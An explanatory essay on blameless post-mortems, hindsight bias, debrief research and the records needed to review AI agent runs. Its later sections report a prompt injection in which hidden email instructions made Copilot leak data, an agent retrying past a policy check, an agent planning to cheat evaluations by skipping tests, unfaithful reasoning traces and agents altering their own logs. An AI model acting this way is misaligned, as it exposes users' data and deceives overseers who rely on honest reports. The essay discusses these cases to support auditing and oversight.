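People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some also read which outcome had supposedly occurred. In all 24 comparisons, knowing an outcome made it seem more likely, by about 11 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as though they didn't know the outcome, the gap was still about 9 points.

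Later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The bias also seems to have several parts that don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcome, the opposite of the usual finding, but they remembered their own forecasts as closer to what had happened than they were. This memory error is the bigger worry for a post-mortem. An engineer who says "I had a bad feeling about that release" may sincerely misremember, and only a note made at the time could show whether they did.

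Etsy's facilitators stop people who start talking about what they "could have" or "should have" done, because such statements only describe what a better outcome would have required. "Phil should have seen that eight tests had failed" is true, but it doesn't explain why a competent engineer looked at the page and saw nothing wrong, and it leads to no remedy beyond telling Phil to look harder.

PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that makes incident-management software, recommends starting the timeline before the incident and working forwards, so that readers see each decision with only the information available at that point. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who had already judged an outcome in hindsight lowered their estimates from about 59% to 49% when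 asked to judge it in foresight. People can apparently correct for what they know when asked, although a lower estimate doesn't prove that they have recovered their earlier view. But Fischhoff's students barely adjusted their estimates when given a similar request.

### Five whys

Many teams look for the causes of a problem by asking why it happened, then asking "why?" of each answer, about five times in all. Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* attributes the method to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of Toyota, in the 1930s, and says it spread to other industries in the 1970s because it was simple. It is quick to learn and at least pushes people past their first answer.

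When a team repeatedly asks why something failed, each answer can lead it away from other causes. In the Bazel outage, builds failed because a certificate had expired. Its renewal had been failing for a month because the certificate still listed a deleted address. Nobody had made a new certificate when they deleted the address, because the documentation didn't mention that they needed to. A team that stopped there would correct only the documentation. But it could also have asked why nobody noticed a month of failed renewals, and found that it had forgotten to set up the alerts it had agreed on. Asking why the outage lasted 13 hours would have led to obsolete emergency instructions and the holidays. Bazel's team dealt with several of these causes because it followed more than one chain of questions.

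Allspaw makes this criticism in Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), using a chain from a textbook on running websites. In the chain, a server failed because an engineer misused an obscure part of the software. The engineer didn't know how to use it because their manager hadn't provided proper training. The chain ends with two people's shortcomings and contains almost nothing about how the engineer used the software or why that seemed right.

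Analysts also choose where to stop tracing causes. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who says they usually stop when they reach a familiar kind of event, a broken rule or something they know how to fix, or when they run out of information. Sometimes they stop at the cause that is least embarrassing to the organisation. They often stop at a person because it is hard to trace causes back through someone's mind.

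The bug in Claude Code was in the software before anyone looked for it, and repairing it stopped the fault. Allspaw therefore goes too far in concluding that investigators construct causes and that "there is nothing waiting to be 'found'", although investigators do choose which of the many conditions around a bug to record and act on. His narrower claim in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) is easier to accept. He argues there that engineers like the idea of a single root cause because it would mean that a single repair could prevent a recurrence.

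He would ask "how?" instead of "why?". The facilitator first asks people for their story without showing them any data, so that the records don't reshape what they remember. The facilitator then repeats the story to check it and picks out the moments when someone made a decision. For each one, the facilitator asks what the person was looking at, what they expected to happen, whether they had seen anything like it before, and whether they were short of time. In answering, engineers describe their work and reveal some of what they take for granted. In another Etsy case, each engineer drew a diagram of how the same system worked. Together, the drawings gave a fuller picture than one engineer's attempt at a complete diagram would have, and they showed where people were unsure.

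The advice about data needs some flexibility, and it is probably best to hear the story first and show the records soon afterwards. Phil's facilitator put his code on the screen almost at once, and the group found the misleading eight only because Phil reopened the page. If he hadn't, he would have sincerely kept reporting a zero.

### Does anyone answer for the failure?

Allspaw writes that engineers at Etsy are "very much on the hook", in reply to the objection that people who face no punishment have less reason to be careful. They owe colleagues a full account of what they did, help design the repair, and teach others to avoid the same mistake. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes staff explaining their errors unprompted and warning others against them.

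A blameless post-mortem requires more from an engineer than a reprimand would, and is more useful to the company. But it depends on engineers caring about their work and what their colleagues think of them. Google's rule that a post-mortem should assume good intentions has the same limitation, because the assumption will occasionally be false.

Aviation and medicine handle such cases through "just culture", which protects honest mistakes but allows punishment for worse conduct. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, a European aviation law, defines just culture as protecting front-line staff from punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. David Marx, who developed a version for healthcare, distinguishes three kinds of behaviour in *Conversation with David Marx, JD*, an interview published by the US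 health agency AHRQ. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that seems justified, such as skipping a check on a patient's identity to save time. Reckless behaviour is knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason.

Phil's misreading was human error. If he had seen the eight and released the code anyway, because tests on that page often failed for no reason, it would have been at-risk behaviour, and the sensible response would be to fix the unreliable tests as well as talk to him. If he had known that the code would bring down the site and released it to meet a deadline, few people would object to disciplining him.

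The boundaries are less clear in practice. AHRQ's *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"* describes Marx's earlier guide for hospital executives, which had four categories, including negligence. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis from Lund University, concludes that Europe cannot realistically expect to agree on where acceptable behaviour ends. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* reports that healthcare organisations readily claim to have a just culture while their personnel policies punish people unfairly.

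However an organisation defines recklessness, it has to learn what happened before deciding whether someone was reckless, and an engineer who expects that decision has a reason to leave things out. Organisations can reduce this problem by reserving discipline for rare, flagrant cases and keeping it out of the post-mortem meeting, but they can't eliminate it without promising not to discipline anyone, even for sabotage.

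People still blame each other even where nobody faces discipline. J. Paul Reed, an engineer cited by PagerDuty, calls the blameless post-mortem a myth because the urge to blame is too deeply rooted in human nature to switch off. He wants teams to be "blame aware" and catch themselves doing it. PagerDuty's suggestions include inviting someone from another team to ask naive questions, and asking what "any responder" might have done instead of what one named person did, much as the Army refers to "the platoon leader". Google gives the example of a vice-president who says somebody must have known a change was a bad idea and asks why no one listened to that person. A tactful engineer could instead ask whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them.

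The person who made the mistake is often their own harshest critic. Etsy opens its post-mortems by promising discussion "without fear of retribution or humiliation", and the former facilitator who wrote for LeadDev found humiliation much harder to prevent. Colleagues rarely wanted revenge, but engineers humiliated themselves, especially when a single click had caused an outage. The facilitator had them tell the whole story at the small meeting beforehand, so that they were less nervous when they told it to the full group.

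## Measured effects of debriefs on performance

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on debriefs, mostly with trainees on simulated tasks. On average, people who review one attempt at a task do clearly better on the next. Far fewer studies have followed an organisation to see whether its reviews stop incidents from recurring, and there appears to be no controlled study of software post-mortems.

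### The effect size d

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as points in a simulator or minutes taken to finish a task. To combine them, researchers convert each result into an effect size called d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (average with debrief − average without debrief) / pooled standard deviation

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the two groups. If trainees average 68 points with a debrief and 60 without, and the pooled standard deviation is 10, then d is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. *Systematic reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) follows a common convention in which 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

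If scores follow a bell curve, d also translates into a rank. At d = 0.79, the average trainee who had a debrief scores above about 79% of those who did not, and at d = 0.5, above about 69%. But d alone can't show whether a gain matters in practice. If nearly all trainees score between 58 and 62, a two-point gain produces a large d but may make no difference to how well they do the job.

### Two meta-analyses

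In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli published the first large meta-analysis of debriefs, pooling the results of 31 studies selected from 1,561 references. The studies included 46 separate samples and 2,136 people or teams. An activity counted as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, discussed specific events and drew on more than one source of information, and if its purpose was to improve rather than to appraise. A coach's lecture or a private diary would not qualify. The average debrief lasted 18 minutes, and the overall effect was d = 0.67.

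Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect they found, d = 0.67, as a 25% improvement in performance, and other researchers repeat the figure. At that effect size, the average person with a debrief scores above about 75% of those without one, which is 25 percentage points above the middle. The other percentages in their tables match the same conversion, so the figure seems to describe a change in rank rather than, for example, a cut in the time a job takes from 100 minutes to 75.

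*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined a larger set of 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found d = 0.79. It also included more kinds of outcome, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the earlier estimate was too low. Paul (2021), who summarised the results for child welfare agencies, lists satisfaction and confidence among the outcomes, along with knowledge, teamwork and task performance.

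Debriefs tend to show larger effects when performance is rated subjectively. In the 2013 analysis, studies that relied on subjective ratings had an average d of 1.07, while those with objective measures averaged 0.58, which is the safer estimate.

Many of the underlying studies were also weak. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared the same people before and after the debrief, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, since the 17 samples with a separate comparison group had a similar average effect (0.72), but researchers often did not assign people to those groups at random. The analysis also included only two unpublished studies. Researchers are less likely to publish trials that find no effect, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

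### What raises or lowers the effect

Three of the 46 samples had very large effects, with d between 2.8 and 4.7. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli could not explain these effects, so they reported their results with and without the three samples. Excluding those samples changes some of the comparisons substantially.

| Type of debrief or study | Samples | d, all samples | d, without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
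| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debrief on teamwork, team's score measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief on teamwork, individuals' scores measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With video or other electronic aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

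Their main recommendation is alignment, meaning that a debrief meant to improve a team should involve the whole team, focus on teamwork, and be judged by the team's performance. With all samples included, aligned team debriefs look about three times as effective as those judged by individual scores. Most of that advantage disappears without the outliers, two of which were in the aligned group. Debriefs with individuals showed a similar difference, 0.71 when they aimed to improve the individual and 0.39 when they aimed to improve a team, but the second figure comes from two samples with 42 people. Alignment is sensible advice, and an evaluator who measures the wrong thing will miss some of the benefit, but the evidence for a large effect is weak.

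The evidence on facilitators conflicts. In the 2013 analysis, debriefs with a facilitator did much better than those without, but only two samples lacked one. According to Paul, Keiser and Arthur found that individuals improved more when an expert led the review, whereas teams improved more when they led it themselves. Perhaps this is because team members can correct each other's accounts, while a person alone needs someone else to do so. The result for teams would also fit the Army's experience that many facilitators lecture. Healthcare may be an exception. *Rapid Response After-Action Review* (Gonzalez, 2023), a report on a hospital project, cites Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis as finding that short reviews led by a facilitator worked best in healthcare.

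Keiser and Arthur also found that reviews were more effective when participants had an objective record of the event, such as a video, although the record mattered less when an expert was reviewing an individual's work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found no clear benefit from video and similar aids. The later analysis included more studies, and its result makes sense for teams, because members often remember the same event differently. Reviews longer than 20 minutes worked better for individuals than for teams. How closely a review followed a set structure made little difference.

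A second meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (2022), examined the kind of task under review. Gonzalez reports that they concluded reviews are more effective after complex tasks, such as resuscitating a patient. This is plausible, since people can often see for themselves what went wrong in a simple task.

Researchers have paid less attention to what technology could add. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (2024) covers 91 studies describing 113 after-action reviews. Technology helped people perform the task itself, as a simulator does, in 92% of these reviews and helped to give them feedback in 52%. It seldom had any other role, and Keiser found little guidance on choosing or using it. The studies are therefore of limited use to an organisation that wants software to help find causes or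 check that people made the agreed changes.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Most organisations that write post-mortems do so only when something goes wrong. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) tested whether people also gain from reviewing what went right. The participants were 98 soldiers in two companies of an elite Israeli unit, who were taking a navigation course. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone without looking at a map, trying to reach about five points as fast as possible. Afterwards, he spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with a commander.

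The unit's reviews had always focused on failures. In the second week of the course, one company kept this approach, and commanders asked each soldier to describe the problems they had met and name three things to improve. In the other company, commanders also asked which decisions had led to success, and each soldier finished by naming three things to improve or keep. The reviews took about the same time in both companies.

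The soldiers who reviewed both successes and failures improved more. Their average score rose from 46 to 76 over three increasingly difficult exercises, while the other company's rose from 54 to 71. The difference in improvement was only borderline statistically significant. The first group also started lower and so had more room to improve, although it finished ahead. The army did not let Ellis and Davidi assign soldiers individually, or include a group that held no reviews or reviewed only successes. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of review and can't show how much either adds to practice alone.

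Interviews with ten soldiers from each company give some idea of what changed. Before the experiment, soldiers named about seven causes for a failure but only about four for a success. A week later, those who had reviewed their successes named about seven causes for a success, while the others still named four. When the second company also began reviewing successes two months later, its figure rose to seven too. The soldiers' explanations also improved. They had tended to explain a success by what they did or felt on the day, but now they more often mentioned planning and studying the route, which they could repeat. This is modest evidence because so few soldiers were interviewed, but the same change in both companies makes it more convincing than the scores alone.

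In a 2006 laboratory experiment, which Ellis and colleagues describe in a later review article, any kind of review helped after a failure, and people improved most when they considered both their correct and their mistaken actions. After a success, they improved most by considering only their mistakes. Ellis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people find it easier to discuss mistakes when the outcome was good, and that after a failure they need to hear that they did something right. A successful run can contain errors that happened to do no harm, and a group that discusses only what went well will miss them. Google's post-mortem template has teams record where they got lucky, which can reveal errors of this kind, but they fill it in only after an incident.

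### How long the benefit lasts

Most experiments test people soon after the review, on a task much like the last one. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that tested people about 12 weeks after training. The researchers randomly assigned 84 students in Chile to two groups and trained both on a computer game about escaping from a burning office building. After each of four practice sessions, one group spent ten minutes in pairs answering questions like the Army's, with a research assistant to keep them on track. The other group read literary passages and answered questions about those. In the later test, the students had to escape from a hotel instead of an office building.

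The reviews had no significant effect on how much skill the students kept. Students who had held reviews lost slightly more over the break and recovered slightly faster, but chance could explain both differences. The reviews had not visibly helped during practice either. The review group was 179 points ahead before the first review and 114 points ahead in the last practice session, when typical scores were around 1,300. Yet students in the review group were consistently more confident that they understood what had helped or hindered them and what to do next (d of about 0.8 to 1.0). Participants' own ratings are evidently a poor measure of whether a review worked.

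The experiment was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. Muñoz and colleagues found only one earlier study that had isolated the long-term effect. In it, anaesthetists who had reviewed a simulated emergency scored 3.5% higher six to nine months later, while a control group's scores did not change. Another study, of medical residents, could not separate the effect of the review from that of practice because its control group had not practised on the simulator before the test.

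Serious incidents often recur after a long gap. The fault in Google's racks returned after three years, when few engineers would have remembered the details of a discussion. If memory fades that much, a post-mortem has to prevent recurrences mainly through changes to software, alerts and procedures. The experiments on trainees do not test the effect of such changes.

The same limit applies to AI agents, since a review improves an agent's next run only if somebody stores the lesson or changes something else. So d = 0.79 can't predict how reviews will affect agents' performance. Tests of how stored lessons change agents' benchmark scores are a closer comparison.

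### From trainees to organisations

Ellis and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which people who watched a film of someone else's review improved as much as people who reviewed their own work. This suggests that reviews can help people who took no part in them, which gives some support to circulating post-mortems, at least among colleagues who do similar tasks. However, reading a document is less vivid than watching a film.

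Researchers have mostly used historical records to study whether whole organisations learn from failure. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, where failures are hard to hide. They concluded that these organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that knowledge gained from failure lasted longer. The University of Colorado Denver announced the result in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), claiming that organisations that "fail spectacularly often flourish more" in the long run.

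Such findings may be partly produced by the method used to reach them. Studies of this type usually keep running totals of each organisation's past successes and failures, and test whether the totals predict its next result. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested this method on simulated data, using 1,000 attempts that each had a fixed 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to find. In one simulation, each past failure still appeared to cut the risk of another by about three percentage points, three times the true risk. Across 1,000 repetitions, the method reported a significant effect about half the time, whereas a sound test would do so only about 5% of the time.

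The error comes from the way the totals grow. The attempts an organisation makes after exactly two failures are a string of successes that ends with the third failure. That failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. A new string of successes usually begins straight after a failure, so each added failure seems to make the next attempt safer. Tossing a coin would produce the same pattern. Standard significance tests are also unreliable for totals that accumulate in this way.

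The researchers then examined more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. The usual method again indicated learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it found in random data. They preferred a simpler test of whether a transplant centre did better after a patient had died within a day of surgery. Centres did slightly worse, with the next patient's risk of dying within a day about 0.7 percentage points higher, against a baseline of about 1.2%. Deaths further back among the previous ten operations made no clear difference.

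Madsen and Desai's calculations may have avoided this problem, but it is a good reason not to rely on their result. The transplant test could miss slower improvements. Centres operated about every nine days on average, so ten operations cover roughly three months, and a centre might need longer to investigate a death and change its procedures. Neither study measured reviews. Organisations that launch rockets presumably investigate most failures, but nobody compared organisations that investigated them well with those that investigated them badly.

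Few studies follow reviews inside a working organisation, and most of them are weak. Gonzalez introduced reviews on a 40-bed ward of a US military hospital after emergencies in which staff had called the rapid response team. Over 15 weeks, staff went from holding no reviews to holding them after about half of these emergencies. Reports of safety problems during such emergencies fell by 75% across the hospital's general adult wards, but most of the other wards were not part of the project, and together the wards had averaged only four reports a month beforehand. Seventeen reviews on one ward are unlikely to have caused most of the fall. The number of reports can also change because staff become more or less willing to make them, as Edmondson's study of drug errors showed.

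*Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a thesis, tested reviews in a more controlled setting. Psychology students held them in their discussion groups for a semester, and the reviews did not improve performance. The students might have had little to gain from discussing coursework this way, but a good average effect doesn't guarantee that reviews will help in every setting.

Case studies help explain why some reviews change an organisation and others do not. *Discerning the quality of organizational learning* compares two successful and two unsuccessful reviews of accidents in an elite Israeli combat unit, using interviews with people closely involved. In the successful cases, the lessons became part of how the unit worked, which depended on winning over its members. The interviewees knew which reviews had succeeded, which could have biased their explanations. Darling and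 colleagues describe a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project and realised that the team was "discovering" mistakes from two earlier failures. The team had found the right lessons each time, so all of its reviews would have counted as successes in a study that measured only the quality of their findings.

There seems to be no controlled study comparing software teams that write post-mortems with similar teams that only repair the fault. A large company could run a fair trial by choosing at random, after each moderate incident, whether the team holds a full post-mortem or just fixes the problem, and then counting similar incidents over the next year or two. It would need to count them from monitoring data, since a more open team may report more incidents. Serious outages are too rare for such a trial, and few managers would agree to leave one unexamined, so the results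 would apply most directly to smaller failures.

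## What the record of an agent run must contain

A review of human work relies heavily on memory and testimony, which can be sincere and still wrong, as Phil's was at Etsy. An agent's harness can store nearly everything the model received and wrote, so a reviewer can read the same results the agent read.

Unlike Phil, a model questioned afterwards usually can't fill gaps in the transcript from memory, so the organisation has to decide what to keep before the run starts.

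### Three kinds of cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) decide what records to keep based on what can cause an incident. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to one person's error. Their framework has three kinds of cause.

*System factors* exist before the task begins. They include the training data, the training method, the harness, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

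*Contextual factors* are specific to the task. The request may be ambiguous, a tool may fail or give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain false or malicious text.

*Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues use the label without assuming that a model thinks like a person. Their example is a coding agent that adds card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and write a duplicate (observation), fail to understand that subscriptions bill customers repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one was available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

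Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain and result from the other two kinds of cause. A reviewer who stops at "the agent misunderstood" therefore makes much the same mistake as one who stops at "engineer error".

Each kind of cause needs different evidence. For system factors, investigators need the system prompt, the harness logs and a history of changes. For contextual factors, they need the user's request, any outside material the agent read, and details of its tools. Cognitive errors show up mainly in the agent's reasoning trace and actions. Ezell and colleagues don't list the user's request as evidence of cognitive errors. That seems too strict, because investigators need the request to tell whether the agent misread it.

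An incident report should be fairly short and include the exact model and system version, a description of the tools, and logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers and the organisations that deploy their agents should keep much more in case investigators ask for it. This includes complete, timestamped inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, and the state of each tool before, during and after use. Developers should also be able to let investigators run the same version again.

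The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that could read a user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could identify a likely cause of each kind using public information. The harness did not catch the malicious input or the harmful output, an attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read, and the model either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or recognised them and complied anyway.

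Those last two possibilities probably need different fixes. Marking email text more clearly as untrusted might help with the first but would do little about the second. The public had no access to the reasoning trace, which could help show which of the two occurred, or to the logs and change history needed to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

### What each field is for

| What to record | Question it answers |
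|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model did the work, and could someone run it again? |
| Full instructions, and everything else the model received | What information did the agent have? |
| Harness configuration and permissions | What could the agent do without asking anyone? |
| Every tool call, with its result and time | What did the agent do, in what order, and what came back? |
| Reasoning trace | What reasons did the model write down before it acted? |
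| State of outside systems before and after | What changed in the world? |
| Human approvals and refusals | Who agreed to which action, and what had they seen? |

A usable record must contain what the model received at each call. The three faults in Claude Code show why recording only the model version is not enough. In each case Anthropic had changed the harness or its instructions, so a log with only the model's name and the user's messages would have looked the same before and after the change. The bug that cleared old reasoning is the hardest to catch, because the conversation could look intact to the user while the model received less of it.

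The record of tool calls must include blocked attempts, retries and approvals as well as completed actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email, which the recipient says disclosed private information. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent tried again with different content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent sent an acceptable email at the first attempt or found a way around the check.

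An auditor who checks a run against a rule can reach one of three results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is too incomplete to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't use it to check a rule that requires approval. If the field exists but is empty, that could mean either that nobody gave approval or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, which would help auditors distinguish these two cases.

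The record must also tie each approval to a specific action and its effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a military officer who approves two requests from a planning agent to cancel strikes. The agent cancels one, then asks for approval again while the other strike remains in the plan. A log of the officer's decisions would show no problem. To detect such failures, the researchers ran 3,300 approval episodes in publicly accessible software and checked what had changed in the system.

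Many organisations can't yet say who was responsible for an agent's actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Some of the other 72% may manage it in most environments, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that accountability may be absent from about three-quarters of deployments.

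### What tracing standards leave out

OpenTelemetry is a project that sets common formats for recording what software does, so that different companies' tools can read the same records. It records each operation as a "span". An agent run becomes a tree of spans, with one for the whole run and, below it, one for each model call and tool call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, several coding agents can export data this way, including VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, although Claude Code's support for full traces is still in beta.

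OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the first row of the table well, with fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the agent's version and the randomness settings. OpenTelemetry's coverage of content is much weaker. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not record instructions, messages or model outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional.

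Suppose again that an agent deleted Bazel's unused address. With the default settings, the trace might show that the agent ran a command-line tool for two seconds without an error. It would not show the command or which address the agent deleted. An organisation that wants to review its agents' work therefore has to change the settings before anything goes wrong.

Some information has no standard field. The software company TinyFish argues in *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* that OpenTelemetry's conventions serve a developer looking for a bug better than an auditor. They identify the software that ran but not who authorised it, and they have no field for a human approval or for the limits of the agent's permissions. OpenTelemetry's lists of fields for agents and tools support this criticism. The lists also include a field for what a tool returned, but none for the state of the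 outside system afterwards.

The conventions may still improve. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they had no official release and were still marked as in development, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Field names can still change, so it makes sense to save the version of the conventions with each record.

Vendors' own formats vary too. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested whether an investigator could recover seven kinds of information about a decision from one worked example in each of six formats. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, equivalent to three and six out of seven. The reasoning trace was the only gap that did not depend on the format. One person did all the classifying, and the examples were illustrations rather than records of real work, so the pilot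 shows that the formats differ but is not a fair basis for ranking them.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

The reasoning trace is the closest thing to a witness statement. Researchers commonly test its reliability by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the trace acknowledges its influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Depending on the model, the traces acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

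Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. An organisation that stores only an agent's closing summary may therefore be discarding the better evidence. These percentages are uncertain because three automatic ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Quiz questions are also very different from agent runs, where much of the text arrives through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with the same cue in either the user's message or a tool's result. The cue's location affected how often the traces recorded a decision to follow it. So a rate measured with hints in the user's message may not apply to a case like EchoLeak, in which the decisive text came from an email.

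Requiring agents to state important decisions in a fixed field would spare reviewers some false alarms about agents acting against their own decisions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) studied agents playing poker in a simulator. When the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, their actions differed from those decisions in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang extracted the decisions from ordinary text instead, the apparent mismatch rose to between 22% and 26%, largely because the method misread them. The agents' decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning than their actions did from their decisions, for instance when an agent misapplied its own rule.

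Some of a reasoning trace may have no bearing on the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine fairly small models often kept writing out their reasoning after their internal signals indicated they had settled on an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a trace can also leave out important parts of a decision, even when nobody has planted a hint.

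A trace is better evidence for what it contains than for what it omits. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests, and a reviewer would be right to take that seriously. But a malicious email that doesn't appear in the trace may still have caused the agent's action, and rerunning the step without the email would be a better test. The OpenAI research they cite also found that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Reviewers should therefore find out whether the developer trained the model with such penalties.

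### Checking that the task succeeded

An agent often ends a run by reporting what it did, and reviewers should check that report against the outside system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a traditional program may stop with an error where it fails, while an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result. The paper includes written files, changed database entries and calls to outside services among the effects that testers need to check.

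The check also has to cover the right system. If an agent had deleted the address for Bazel's team and reported doing so, looking up the address would have confirmed the report but not revealed the problem, which was that the certificate still listed the address. Whoever sets the task should consider which other systems it could affect and save their state before and after the run, because someone may have repaired them by the time of the review.

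### Storage costs and private data

According to Huo and colleagues, a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). That is well under a megabyte of ordinary text and costs very little to store once. But a harness commonly resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If a run has 40 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but saving the full input at every step means storing about 2 million. Screenshots and copies of databases can add much more.

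A harness can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing which pieces it sent at each call. In Claude Code's case, those lists would have shown that the old reasoning was no longer being sent. For live systems with a lot of data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting references to it in the trace. This also lets an organisation show engineers the timings without showing them customers' messages.

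Privacy is a harder problem because a transcript may include medical details, private emails or passwords. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redaction, time limits on storage, or keeping only a summary of where information came from. All of these can destroy evidence. Redacting the email in an attack like EchoLeak could remove the hidden instructions that explain it. A sensible compromise, close to what Ezell and colleagues propose, is to circulate a redacted transcript and keep the full one for a few authorised investigators.

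In May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage, which could make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues support a default period that companies extend when an incident needs investigating. They would also allow longer storage for riskier work, such as helping users with financial decisions.

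A 30-day retention period would have been too short for Bazel, whose outage came 57 days after the team deleted the address. If an agent had deleted it, the record would have expired almost four weeks before anyone had a reason to read it. A working alert would have notified the team of the first failed renewal after about 27 days, roughly three days before the record expired. Organisations should base the retention period on how long their mistakes usually take to surface. They could also keep commands, permissions and approvals for longer than the full text, since these take up little space and are often less private.

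### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with command-line access may be able to edit or delete its own log if the log is on the same machine. It might do so by accident while freeing disk space, on an attacker's instructions, or to conceal a failure. Reviewers can't rely on the rest of a log once part of it has been altered, which is why Nian and colleagues treat the integrity of the evidence as the foundation for everything else.

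A record's protection against tampering can be graded on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At the second, an append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, a hash-chained log links each entry to the previous one with a short code computed from the previous entry's contents, so changing an entry breaks the later links. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

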